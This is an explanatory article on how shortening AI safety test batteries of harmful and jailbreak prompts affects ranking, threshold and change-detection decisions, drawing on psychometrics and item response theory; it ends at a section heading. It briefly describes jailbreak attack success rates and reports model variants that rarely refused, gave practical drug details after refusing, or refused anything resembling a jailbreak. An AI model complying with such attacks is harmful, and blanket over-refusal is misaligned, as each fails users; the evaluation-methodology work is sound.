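# What is lost when AI safety test batteries are shortened

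## What a safety test battery is and what a short form of it is for

A safety test battery is a fixed set of prompts that evaluators give a language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to measure how often it gives help that it should withhold. Some prompts ask outright for help with a crime or a weapon. Others put the same request inside a jailbreak, which is wording crafted to get past the model's safeguards. Some batteries also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Developers, government institutes and independent testers run these batteries. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) write in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that the results shape leaderboards, release decisions and marketing.

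A full battery can contain thousands of prompts. Evaluators who need frequent or quick results use a short form, a smaller set of prompts meant to stand in for the full battery. Psychologists have shortened questionnaires in the same way for decades. Every cut loses some information, but the loss may make the score unusable for one purpose without affecting another, so evaluators need to decide what the short form is for before they decide how long it should be.

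### From request to score

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks for AI systems, released a jailbreak battery in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Testers start with a seed prompt, a plain request for something harmful, and record the model's response to it. Then they apply a known attack to the same seed and record the response to the altered version. A judge decides whether each response is safe, and the score is the share of unsafe responses.

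The judge may be a person, a classifier (a small model trained to sort text into categories) or another language model. Maple and colleagues use a chain of language models that checks whether the response is a refusal and decodes any disguised text. The chain also gives the response two marks from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harm as acceptable and one for how much practical help it contains. In nine of the eleven hazard categories, a 2 on either mark makes the response a violation. In the other two, privacy and sexual content, only the mark for practical help counts.

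The usual summary figure is the attack success rate. Maple and colleagues calculate it by dividing the number of violating responses under attack by the number of responses judged under attack. When each harmful goal gets one attempt, this equals the share of goals on which the judge finds the model complied. With several attempts per goal, the two figures can differ, because an attacker who needs the information only once succeeds even if just one of five attempts works. Averaged over eight models, the share of unsafe responses in the MLCommons benchmark rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack.

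A battery is made up of items, each consisting of a prompt and a rule for judging the response. The rule is part of the item because a different rule can reverse the result. HarmBench, a widely used battery of harmful requests, counts a success when the response contains an unambiguous instance of the harmful behavior. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports that a number of the labels flipped when some of the same material was judged under a policy modeled on the MLCommons hazard categories, especially on borderline topics such as cybersecurity and weapons. Batteries also use different kinds of rules. Among the eight that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied, AdvBench looks for set phrases in the response, Do-Not-Answer uses a classifier, and HarmBench uses a language model.

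Judges also make mistakes. Compared with human labels, the MLCommons judge passed 16.4% of the violating responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as violations. The second figure cannot hold for the whole benchmark, since a judge that flagged 37.9% of all safe responses would have reported an unsafe share far above 18.65%. It is probably high because the human-labeled sample, which consisted entirely of responses to attacks, was hard to judge. A score is a count of the judge's verdicts, so it includes the judge's errors, and shortening the battery does not correct them.

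### How large the batteries are

Published batteries differ in size by a factor of more than 200. The counts below come from *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) and *JailBound* (2026), except those for the two MLCommons sets, which come from Maple and colleagues.

| Battery | Prompts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| JailBound | 26,554 | nine types of attack |
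| AILuminate (MLCommons), per language | more than 24,000 | twelve hazard categories |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | multiple-choice questions in seven categories |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 314 narrow risk categories |
| SG-Bench | 1,442 | malicious queries, six types of attack |
| AdvBench | 520 | harmful instructions |
| HarmBench | 400 | direct harmful requests |
| MLCommons Jailbreak v1.0, before attacks | 264 | eleven hazard categories |
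| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | five harm areas, for rapid screening |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | resistance to jailbreaks |

These figures also vary between papers. HarmBench has 400 prompts in the study by Spagliardi and colleagues and 510 in *JailBound*. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) uses a HarmBench set of 300, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues end up with 296 after dropping items that went unanswered or that every model handled alike. Two papers that report HarmBench scores may therefore have used different sets of prompts, and a reader cannot tell this from the scores alone.

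The number of runs also depends on how many attacks are applied to each prompt and how often each run is repeated. The few-shot study applies six attacks to the 520 requests in AdvBench, which makes 3,120 prompts. If an evaluator combines each of the 264 MLCommons seeds with each of the eleven attacks in the published results, one model has to produce 2,904 responses under attack, plus 264 without. A model can also answer the same prompt differently each time, so a careful evaluator repeats each run. Spagliardi and colleagues estimate that applying current procedures in full to modern suites of safety benchmarks would take on the order of 100,000 responses.

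### Why evaluators cut them

Saving money is a weaker reason to shorten a battery than one might expect, at least for a single run. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the price of one of the strongest public models as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A token is a fragment of text, usually shorter than a word. If a prompt takes 200 tokens and a response takes 1,000, close to the cap of 1,024 that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set, one response costs about four cents. At that rate, 400 responses cost about $17 and 100,000 cost about $4,200.

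Test batteries become expensive because the numbers of prompts, attacks and repeats multiply. Sending 400 prompts, each plain and under ten attacks, and repeating everything five times produces 22,000 responses and costs about $900. A developer who wants to run the same test on 50 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) would need 1.1 million responses and about $46,000, not including the cost of judging the responses.

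Judging responses by hand soon costs more than generating them. At two minutes each, 22,000 responses would occupy one person for more than 700 hours. The MLCommons team had nine reviewers label the same 40 responses to measure how well they agreed, then had a single reviewer label the remaining 819 responses in its reference set. Automated judges are cheaper, but a judge with several stages may need several model calls per response, so the cost of judging grows with the size of the battery.

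Release schedules also limit how long a test can take. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that tests models for developers, received early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its first findings four days later. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant, running without the separate classifiers that normally screen biological requests, rarely refused on one benchmark. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused every request on that task. New launch candidates arrived on 6 November, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. A test that takes two weeks to run and judge would have been of little use on that schedule. The episode also supports retesting, since variants built on the same checkpoint behaved in opposite ways within a fortnight.

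New models are released in quick succession. In eleven weeks of autumn 2026, OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, an update on *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, an *Addendum* for GPT-6.1 Terra and a *GPT-6.2 System Card*. A system card is the report on capabilities and safety that a developer issues with a model, and at least the first three of these documents have a section on jailbreaks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues want testing to happen even more often. They propose short tests for comparing training methods, tracking individual checkpoints, and detecting changes caused by fine-tuning, model compression or a new system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message).

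None of this supports using a short form when the battery is small and will be run only once. Spagliardi and colleagues advise running the full set then, because choosing which prompts to keep takes effort and relies on assumptions that running the full set does not.

### Small sets in current use

The MLCommons seeds were cut from a public practice set of about 12,000 prompts, of which roughly one in 45 was kept. Maple and colleagues ran the practice set on twelve models and selected the prompts that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two. They ranked those prompts by how many models had responded safely and took the top 75 in each hazard category. Two reviewers then chose 24 out of each 75, preferring short, clear requests that all the attacks could transform.

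This way of choosing seeds is sensible for the benchmark's purpose. Maple and colleagues want to know how much worse a model behaves under attack, so they need requests that most models refuse when asked plainly. But this choice also makes the seeds a poor guide to the score a model would get on all 12,000 prompts, and the documentation states that they are not a random sample of each hazard. The number of seeds is also small. Eight models received the 24 violent-crime seeds, which gives 192 responses to plain requests, and the published unsafe share of 1.56% is three of those responses.

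Developers' own batteries tend to be broad. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports a test of single requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages. The card also describes work by outside testers, whose sets vary widely in size. The testing firm 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts, while the security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 24 coding scenarios and 200 queries. Half of the queries were harmful and half were dual-use, meaning that they have both legitimate and dangerous applications. The attacker got useful information out of the model for two of the 200. This result is useful for showing which two queries succeeded and what the model gave away, not for estimating a rate across all possible misuse.

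Researchers have built much smaller sets. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, built three tests of 25 items each from a suite of 5,255, and they recommend that leading laboratories and evaluators adopt the approach. Spagliardi and colleagues got a usable ranking of models on AIR-Bench 2024 from six prompts.

The 25-item tests are static short forms, in which every model gets the same items. The six-prompt result came from an adaptive test, which chooses each next item based on the model's answers so far. Both studies use item response theory, a family of statistical models that predict each response from a trait of the test-taker and properties of the item. A static form is simpler to run and share. An adaptive test usually needs fewer items to reach the same accuracy, but it gives each model a different set, so evaluators cannot compare responses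 prompt by prompt.

### What psychologists learned first

Psychologists have long shortened their tests. A survey by Kruyen, Emons and Sijtsma, cited in *Meta-Heuristics in Short Scale Construction*, covered five years of six leading journals and found 164 abbreviated tests, in about 7% of the articles reviewed. Researchers have cut the NEO personality inventory, for example, from 240 questions to versions of 60, 44 and 10. Their reasons resemble those of AI evaluators. Each question dropped from a large survey saves money, and, as *Development of the Spence Children's Anxiety Scale* notes, researchers who study many traits at once often see no practical way to give people a full questionnaire for each.

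Reviewers were suspicious of short forms, and some opposed them altogether. *On the sins of short-form development* (2000) attributes this distrust to authors who assumed that the short test would keep the merits of the long one and checked this only weakly. The paper still defends short forms that meet a high standard of proof.

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores between test-takers that reflects real differences rather than measurement noise. *Updating the Aesthetic Fluency Scale* cut a 36-item questionnaire from the psychology of the arts to 10 items, and a standard estimate of reliability fell from 0.96 to 0.84, which means that noise rose from 4% of the variation to 16%. The two versions still ranked the 2,480 people in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.95 (a value of 1 would mean an identical order). The short version could therefore be good enough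 for comparing broad groups, but the added noise is more of a concern when the score is used to make a decision about one person.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what it is said to measure. A reliable battery can still lack validity. Three of the eight models in the MLCommons benchmark gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. These models may be robust, but Maple and colleagues also consider that the models may have failed to understand the altered prompts, that the judge may have failed to decode disguised responses, or that the models may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. The low attack success rate is good news about safety only if the first explanation is right. If the full battery cannot show which explanation is right, a short form cannot either, however its prompts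 are chosen. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues make a similar point about their own short tests, which reproduce the full benchmarks with fewer items but do not show that those benchmarks predict how safely a model behaves once people are using it.

### Four uses, and an example

A safety test battery might have 400 prompts, with 50 in each of eight harm categories: violent crime, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, illegal drugs, self-harm, hate, and privacy. Every prompt is a plain request, the model answers once, and a judge marks the response safe or unsafe. An evaluator could make a static short form of 40 prompts by drawing five at random from each category. Whether 40 is enough depends on how the evaluator will use the result.

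*Ranking models.* Suppose one model fails 20 of the 400 prompts and another fails 100. On the short form they would fail about 2 and about 10, so their order would very likely stay the same. Published results look most impressive for ranking. With six adaptively chosen prompts out of 5,694, Spagliardi and colleagues reached a rank correlation of 0.91 with the full AIR-Bench 2024, on models that were not used to build the test. However, those models came from a varied pool of 82, while a developer comparing this week's checkpoint with last week's has two models that may differ by a handful of responses.

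*Estimating the score on the full battery.* If the evaluator keeps the 40 prompts on which earlier models disagreed most, the ranking may well improve. But a model that fails 5% of the full battery could fail 30% of these prompts, so publishing 30% as its failure rate would be badly wrong. An evaluator with enough earlier models can correct the error by learning how short scores translate into full ones, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fit a curve to do this. Their results also show that a test with more accurate score estimates does not always rank models better. Their 25-item test of truthfulness had a smaller typical error than their test of refusal strictness (0.041 against 0.047) but ranked models less accurately (a rank correlation of 0.83 against 0.94). A likely reason is that models' truthfulness scores are closer together, so even a small error can change their order.

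*Deciding whether a model passes a threshold.* A company might release a model only if it fails no more than 8 of the 400 prompts, or 2%. A model with 8 failures would pass and a model with 16 would not. On the 40-prompt form, the first should show about one failure and the second between one and two, so the form that easily ranked two very different models is close to useless for this decision. Shortening a battery can also change what the threshold means. MLCommons reserves its top grade for systems with a violation rate of 0.1% or less. On 12,000 prompts, a model could fail twelve times and still earn the grade, but on the 264 plain seeds a single failure is 0.38%, so a model must have no failures to earn it.

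*Finding specific failures.* Suppose finally that a model fails just three of the 400 prompts, all of them about chemical and biological weapons. There is a 72% chance that the 40-prompt form contains none of the three. The estimated failure rate would then be zero, which is off by less than one percentage point. Few people would mind that error in an overall rate, but a tester looking for dangerous behavior would have missed all three failures.

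Real results show this pattern too, though less starkly. Without a system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of Anthropic's single harmful requests, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. Most of that small gap came from one policy area, illegal substances, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5 describes its overall performance as broadly comparable to that of Opus 5, but in longer conversations the model had improved on biological weapons and got worse on tracking and surveillance. An evaluator who saw only the total score would have seen little change in either case.

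If the evaluator instead kept all 50 weapons prompts and dropped the other 350, the short form would catch all three failures in the example with an eighth of the full battery's prompts. But it would not test fraud, self-harm or the other five categories, and ranking models by their weapons score could produce a quite different order from ranking them on the full battery.

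## How many prompts a comparison needs

A few dozen prompts are enough to rank two very different models, but comparing two checkpoints of the same model may take thousands. Psychologists usually report the precision lost by shortening a test as a drop in reliability. For a decision about one model, the error in its estimated failure rate is more informative, and that error can become too large for the estimate to be useful even when reliability still seems acceptable.

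### Reliability and length

Since 1910 psychologists have had a formula, named after Spearman and Brown, that forecasts the reliability of a test after a change in its length. If the original test has reliability r, the new one has

r_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

where k is the new length divided by the old. Suppose that the 400-prompt example battery has a reliability of 0.98. Cutting it to 40 prompts makes k equal to 0.1, and the formula gives 0.098 / 0.118, or about 0.83. At 20 prompts the result is about 0.71.

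Sijtsma (2012), in *Future of Psychometrics*, explains the reasoning behind the formula. Each item contributes a real component and a random error to the total score. A test-taker's real components all push the score in the same direction, so the variance of their sum across test-takers grows with the square of the number of items. The errors partly cancel, so the variance of their sum grows only in proportion to the number of items. The ratio of real variance to error variance is therefore proportional to the test's length. A reliability of 0.98 means a ratio of 49 to 1. Keeping a tenth of the prompts reduces the ratio to 4.9 to 1, which gives the reliability of 0.83 above, and keeping a twentieth reduces it to 2.45 to 1. Early cuts lower reliability less than later ones. Going from 400 prompts to 200 lowers it by only 0.02, while going from 40 to 20 lowers it by 0.12.

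The formula assumes that items are interchangeable, each equally closely related to the trait and equally noisy. Real items often break this assumption, as *Meta-Heuristics in Short Scale Construction* points out. *Comparative Reliability of 108 Scales and their Short-Form Counterparts*, by Sibley, Stronge and colleagues, gives an idea of how much that matters. They pooled answers from 8,977 people and compared full questionnaires from personality and social psychology with the few questions that a large New Zealand survey uses in their place. A 30-item scale of right-wing authoritarianism had a reliability of 0.92 and its six-item version 0.68, slightly below the 0.71 that the formula gives.

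The formula's predictions were much less accurate for other scales. Historical Negation and Symbolic Exclusion, two eight-item scales of social attitudes, both start at a reliability of about 0.90, and the survey uses three items from each. The formula predicts 0.77 for both short forms. The actual figures were 0.69 and 0.85, so the choice of items changed reliability by more than the formula's error for the authoritarianism scale. Sibley and colleagues derived these figures from a statistical model of the full questionnaires, without giving the short forms separately, so the figures don't reflect any change in how people answer when they see only three questions.

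Safety prompts also differ in how well they distinguish models. A prompt that every model refuses doesn't help distinguish them, so dropping it doesn't reduce reliability. On average, the formula gives a fair estimate of the reliability of a randomly drawn set of prompts, but a deliberately chosen set can be more or less reliable than the formula predicts.

Reliability also depends on the models in the pool. Suppose models fail 20% of prompts on average, and their true failure rates have a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. On the full battery of 400 prompts, chance adds an error of about 2 points, which gives a reliability of 0.98. If the pool contains only one developer's recent models, with the same average but a standard deviation of 3 points, chance adds the same error on the full battery, but reliability falls to 0.69. On 40 prompts, it is 0.18. A published reliability from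 a varied pool is therefore a poor guide to comparisons within one model family.

### Sound group results and wrong individual decisions

*On the shortcomings of shortened tests* (Kruyen, Emons and Sijtsma, 2013) surveyed 164 abbreviated tests and examined how their makers and users had dealt with the loss of reliability and validity. It warns that shortening a test can substantially affect both research and decisions about individuals, though the size of the effect can differ greatly between the two. In *Shortening the S-STAI* (2013), the same psychologists shortened a 20-item anxiety questionnaire and found that the reliability of the total score fell only a little, while measurement precision fell a lot. They concluded that the short versions seemed acceptable for research but might be a problem in the clinic.

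Researchers can tolerate noise in individual scores because they average over many people, so the errors mostly cancel. A clinician assessing one patient has only that patient's score. An evaluator deciding whether to release a model is in the same position, even if the battery's published reliability came from a study of a hundred models.

Sijtsma shows that a short test can have acceptable reliability and still measure individuals imprecisely. On a 20-item questionnaire with a reliability of 0.90, a person who scores exactly halfway up the scale has a 90% confidence interval that covers 13% of the scale. On a five-item version the reliability is 0.70, which many researchers would consider satisfactory for such a short test, but the interval covers 26% of the scale. If the cut-off for treatment is 60% of the maximum score, only the 20-item version is precise enough to place this person below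 it with some confidence.

*On the Consistency of Individual Classification Using Short Scales* (Emons, Sijtsma and Meijer, 2007) simulated people on either side of a cut-off for treatment and measured what share of those who needed treatment would be classified correctly in at least 90% of repetitions of the test. The table gives the results for items scored right or wrong, with every item set at the difficulty most useful for the decision. The lower figure in each range is for items with weak discrimination (the chance of passing rises slowly with ability), and the higher figure is for those with strong discrimination.

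| Items | Half of people need treatment | 5% of people need treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 46–66% | 17–33% |
| 12 | 61–76% | 31–48% |
| 20 | 70–82% | 42–58% |
| 40 | 79–87% | 55–71% |

The study's abstract gives the figure for short tests as 50% at most, and *Meta-Heuristics in Short Scale Construction* repeats it. As the table shows, that is too pessimistic when half the group needs treatment. It is about right when few people do, because most people beyond an extreme cut-off are only just beyond it. Most unsafe models could well be only just beyond the cut-off too, if developers have already fixed the ones that fail badly.

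The same calculation works for the earlier release rule, which allows failures on at most 2% of prompts. The full battery gives the correct verdict at least nine times in ten if a model's true failure rate is below about 1.4% or above about 3.2%. On 40 prompts, a single failure is already 2.5%, so the model has to pass every one. The verdict is then correct less than nine times in ten for true rates between about 0.3% and 5.6%. A model with a true rate of 4%, twice the limit, would be released about one time in five.

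Detecting a change in the same test-taker is harder still, because both scores contain error. If the two errors are independent and equally large, the error in the difference is 1.4 times the error in either score. Sijtsma reports simulations in which patients improved by half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. A ten-item test detected the improvement in 58% of cases and a five-item test in 39%. When patients improved by a quarter of a standard deviation, even a 20-item test detected it in only 37% of cases. Kruyen, Emons and Sijtsma (2014), in *Assessing individual change using short tests and questionnaires*, found that shorter tests carry a higher risk of wrong conclusions about whether a client has changed. A developer who compares successive checkpoints on a short form is also trying to detect this kind of change.

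### The error in a difference between two models

An attack success rate is a proportion. If a model's true failure rate is p and the evaluator draws n prompts at random, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. This formula covers only the error due to which prompts are drawn. Variation between repeated runs and judges' mistakes add more noise.

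Let Model A fail 10% of prompts and Model B 5%. If each model gets its own random set of n prompts, the variances add, and the standard error of the difference is

√((0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / n)

With 40 prompts per model, this is 5.9 percentage points, more than the 5-point difference the evaluator wants to measure. With 400 prompts per model, it is 1.9 points.

Giving both models the same prompts reduces the error. Some prompts are harder to refuse than others, and a set that happens to contain many of them makes both models look worse. On shared prompts that bad luck cancels out of the comparison, because a prompt that both models fail, or both pass, has no effect on the difference. Only the prompts that split the models count. If Model A alone fails 6% of prompts, Model B alone fails 1%, and both fail another 4%, the standard error is

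√((0.06 + 0.01 − (0.06 − 0.01)²) / n)

or 4.1 points with 40 prompts and 1.3 with 400.

| Prompts | Standard error, separate prompts | Standard error, same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.3 points | 5.8 points |
| 40 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| 200 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 400 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Pairing requires no extra testing with a static short form, since every model already gets the same prompts. The evaluator only has to keep the result for each prompt as well as the total. Pairing helps more when the models' failures overlap more. If Models A and B failed independently, they would both fail on only 0.5% of prompts, and pairing would not help. Checkpoints of one model probably share most of their failures, so pairing should help most when comparing checkpoints, where the differences are smallest.

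An evaluator needs far more than 40 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between Models A and B at the usual 5% significance level. It takes a little over 200 prompts if both models answer the same ones, or about 430 per model if they answer different ones.

These calculations treat the prompts as a sample from a much larger pool of possible requests. If an evaluator only wants to estimate the result on the full 400 prompts, the error from a random 40 is about 5% smaller than in the table, because those 40 make up a tenth of the battery. The full battery then has no sampling error. But few people care about those 400 prompts for their own sake, and the full battery does have sampling error as an estimate of how a model handles such requests in general.

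The standard error is also a poor basis for a confidence interval when failures are few. The usual interval is the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors. With two failures in 40 prompts, it runs from −2% to 12%, but a failure rate can't be negative. With no failures, the estimated error is exactly zero, even though 40 safe responses can't establish that the model never fails. The method assumes a normal distribution, but a count with an expected value of 2 has a lopsided one, cut off at zero and with a long tail above. And because the error is estimated from the observed rate, a sample that happens to contain few failures also gives a small estimate of the error.

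Wilson's score interval avoids both faults. It contains every possible true rate that is compatible with the observed count, judged by the standard error that rate would imply. For two failures in 40, it runs from 1.4% to 16.5%. For 20 failures in 400, the same observed rate of 5%, it runs from 3.3% to 7.6%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, is a more cautious alternative.

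For two models tested on the same prompts, the exact version of McNemar's test uses only the prompts that one model failed and the other passed. If the models were equally safe, each such prompt would be equally likely to be failed by either model. If there are five such prompts and Model A failed them all, the two-sided p-value is 6.25%, just above the usual 5% threshold. With six, it is 3.1%. A short form that produces fewer than six such prompts therefore cannot establish a difference at the 5% level, even if one model failed them all. In the example, 40 prompts produce about three.

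### The smallest difference a short test can detect

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how well short tests rank pairs of real models. The benchmarks they used test knowledge and reasoning, but the method also applies to safety tests. They group pairs of models by the difference in their full-benchmark scores, in steps of half a percentage point, and count how often the short test ranks the better model higher in each group. The minimum detectable ability difference is the smallest difference at which the short test does this at least 80% of the time. By that standard, an evaluator can rely on a short test with a minimum detectable difference of 10 points only when comparing models at least 10 points apart on the full benchmark.

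Yauney and colleagues used four benchmarks: MMLU, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA. The first three have between 5,761 and 12,032 questions each, and GPQA has 448. They took the results from public leaderboards, which covered 366 models for MMLU and 470 for the others. In each of 50 trials, they randomly divided the models into a group of up to 300 for choosing the questions and a group for testing the choice. They also split each benchmark in half so that they could check a short test against questions that weren't used to build it. They compared four methods of choosing questions with two kinds of random sampling, at sizes from 10 to 1,000 questions.

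With 10 questions, no method could reliably order models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard or 6.5 on GPQA. (The abstract gives 4 points for BIG-Bench Hard, but the detailed results give 6.) Most methods required much larger gaps. On BIG-Bench Hard, the best method was Anchor Points, which groups questions that earlier models handled alike and keeps the central question of each group. The other methods required a gap of almost 15 points. On MMLU, choosing 10 questions at random required a gap of 20 points, and tinyBenchmarks, which uses item response theory, required 12.5.

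Careful selection loses its advantage as the test grows. At around 250 questions (200 for GPQA), random sampling was competitive with every other method, and all of them could detect differences of 2 points or less. Anchor Points was the worst method at 1,000 questions, and Yauney and colleagues suspect this is because its groups become too uneven. On MMLU-Pro, 47% of the groups then consist of a single question, while the largest tenth hold half of all the questions, so the number of questions each chosen one represents varies widely. An evaluator who can run a few hundred prompts may therefore gain little from a selection method that needs the past results of many models.

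Short tests drawn from a whole benchmark did almost as well on the unseen half of the questions as on the half they came from. Short tests built separately for each subject did slightly worse on unseen questions. A test designer who picks five prompts for each harm category may face a similar loss, but results from law or chemistry exams can't show how large that loss would be.

The most relevant result for safety testing comes from a comparison of similar models. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 models of 8 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, no method could reliably detect a difference of less than 5 points, so the test could not reliably order the 51% of pairs that were within 5 points of each other. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods needed a gap of 2 points and so could not reliably order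 21% of the pairs.

When a short test misses the 80% standard for reliability, its ordering is still weak evidence that the model it ranks higher is better. On MMLU-Pro, with 10 questions and models 2 points apart, the best methods put the better model ahead in up to 65% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

A comparison can meet the 80% criterion without giving strong evidence that the models differ. On 40 random shared prompts, Models A and B would come out in the right order about 82% of the time, tie 13% of the time and come out in the wrong order 5% of the time, which meets the criterion. Yet McNemar's exact test would find a significant difference on those 40 prompts only about 2% of the time. The criterion suits a developer who compares many checkpoints and can tolerate some mistakes because later tests will correct them. A public statement that Model B is safer than Model A needs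 the stricter test and several times as many prompts.

### High rank correlations and close models

Studies of short tests often measure success by the rank correlation between the short test's ranking of models and the full test's. Kendall's tau, the version Yauney and colleagues examine, is 1 minus twice the share of pairs in the wrong order. A tau of 0.74 therefore means 13% of pairs are in the wrong order, but it does not show which ones. They are mostly pairs of models with similar scores, because a short test rarely ranks a very bad model above a very good one.

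A high rank correlation does not show that a short test can tell similar models apart. Suppose 50 models fall into ten groups of five, with large gaps between the groups and tiny differences within them, and a short test orders the groups perfectly but orders the models within each group at random. Only 100 of the 1,225 possible pairs are within a group, and the test gets about half of those wrong. Kendall's tau is then about 0.92, and Spearman's correlation, which is based on how many places each model moves, is about 0.99. Both are high, although the test is no better than chance at choosing between two models in the same group. Spagliardi and colleagues got a correlation of 0.91 from six prompts on a pool of varied models, which doesn't show whether six prompts can rank similar ones.

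The correlation also depends on how widely the models' scores are spread, even when the test detects a given gap equally well. With 10 questions chosen by Anchor Points, Yauney and colleagues found a tau of 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and only 0.43 on GPQA, although the minimum detectable difference was 6 points on both. Models' scores ranged from 25% to 75% on BIG-Bench Hard but only from 21% to 45% on GPQA, so GPQA had more pairs of models too close to distinguish.

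The same effect makes the top of a ranking look more stable than the middle. Among the 32 similar models, the leader was more than 5 points ahead of about two thirds of the others, while a model in the middle differed by that much from only a third. A short test that consistently identifies the best model may still rank the models below it in the wrong order.

Average error in the estimated score is not a reliable measure of how well a set of prompts compares models, because an error that all the models share doesn't change their ranking. On MMLU-Pro, 100 questions chosen by Anchor Points gave less accurate scores than 100 random ones but could detect smaller differences between models.

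Comparing models takes more prompts when most of them refuse nearly everything. Suppose that Model C fails 2% of prompts and Model D fails 1%. The ratio is the same as between Models A and B, but the difference is only one percentage point. The noise also shrinks, because rare failures vary less from one draw of prompts to the next, but it shrinks by less than the difference. With 400 separate prompts per model, the difference between A and B is 2.7 standard errors, while the difference between C and D is only 1.2. Reaching 2.7 for C and D would take more than 2,100 prompts per model.

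On a 40-prompt form, a tie becomes the most likely single result. If Models C and D overlap in their failures as much as A and B do, there is a 41% chance that neither fails any of the 40 prompts. Yauney and colleagues count a tie as a failure to order the models. This is sensible because two perfect scores give a developer no reason to prefer either model. A short form can give every model on a leaderboard a perfect score even when the full battery would have separated them.

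For the same reason, evaluators should not carry over the figures of 250 questions and 2 points from the capability benchmarks. Scores on those benchmarks were spread widely enough that a test able to detect 2-point differences could order most pairs of models, but such a test could not reliably order any pair of models that both fail between 0.5% and 2% of prompts. The procedure does carry over. An evaluator with prompt-by-prompt results from earlier models can draw short forms of several lengths, count how often each one orders the pairs correctly at each gap, and choose the length that suits the gaps of interest. Once the responses exist, the counting takes a few seconds.

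The differences between models can be very small. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 were 1.67 percentage points apart on Anthropic's test of single harmful requests. If their published rates were the true ones, an evaluator using separate prompts for each model would need about 2,400 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Giving both models the same prompts would lower that number, by an amount that depends on how many failures they share. On 40 prompts, Fable 5.1 would fail about two on average, and Opus 5 between one and two.

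## Choosing which prompts to keep

Two short forms of the same length can differ substantially in precision, because responses to some prompts may narrow the estimate of a model's safety far more than responses to others. Item response theory (IRT) quantifies this difference, and most recent methods for shortening safety batteries rely on it. In published tests, choosing prompts with IRT usually works better than choosing them at random when the short form has 10 or 25 prompts, but the advantage has often disappeared by 50.

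### Ability, difficulty and information

Spagliardi and colleagues and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues both use the two-parameter IRT model, which gives the probability that a language model responds safely to a prompt as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the language model's ability, meaning its general tendency to respond safely. The prompt has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of passing, and the discrimination sets how quickly that chance rises with ability. A model one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time if a is 1 and 88% of the time if a is 2. Both studies scale ability so that a typical model is at 0 and one unit is roughly one standard deviation across models.

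Software estimates these values together from a table of past results, with a row for each model and a column for each prompt. It searches for the values that make the recorded passes and failures most probable.

Once the values are available, an evaluator can calculate how much each prompt would contribute to the measurement of a particular model. The statistician R. A. Fisher defined information as the reciprocal of the variance of an estimate, as Baker and Kim (2017), in *The Information Function*, explain. For the two-parameter model, the information from one item is

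I = a²P(1 − P)

A prompt with a discrimination of 2 that the model passes half the time contributes information of 2² × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.0. A prompt with a discrimination of 1 that the model passes 99% of the time contributes 1² × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. The evaluator learns little from the second prompt because the model was almost certain to pass it.

Information adds up across prompts, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1/√(total information). Ten prompts of the first kind give a total of 10 and a standard error of about 0.32, about a third of the typical difference between models. An evaluator would need about 1,000 prompts of the second kind to get the same standard error.

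The sum is correct only if responses are independent once ability is taken into account. Two near-identical requests for the same fraud scheme violate this assumption, since a model that complies with one will almost certainly comply with the other. The sum includes them as two separate pieces of evidence, although together they provide barely more evidence than one.

A prompt with high discrimination is also useful over a narrower range of abilities. When a model is two units above a prompt's difficulty, the prompt contributes 0.07 units of information if its discrimination is 2 and 0.10 if its discrimination is 1. A short form made up of the prompts with the highest discrimination can therefore measure average models very well but the safest models badly.

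The simpler Rasch model gives every prompt the same discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested that restriction on eight safety benchmarks and rejected it on all of them, since the fitted discriminations varied roughly tenfold within each one. But the Rasch model scored better on seven of the eight under a criterion that penalizes extra parameters more heavily, which suggests that about 170 AI models are barely enough to estimate a separate discrimination for every prompt.

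### Choosing without past results

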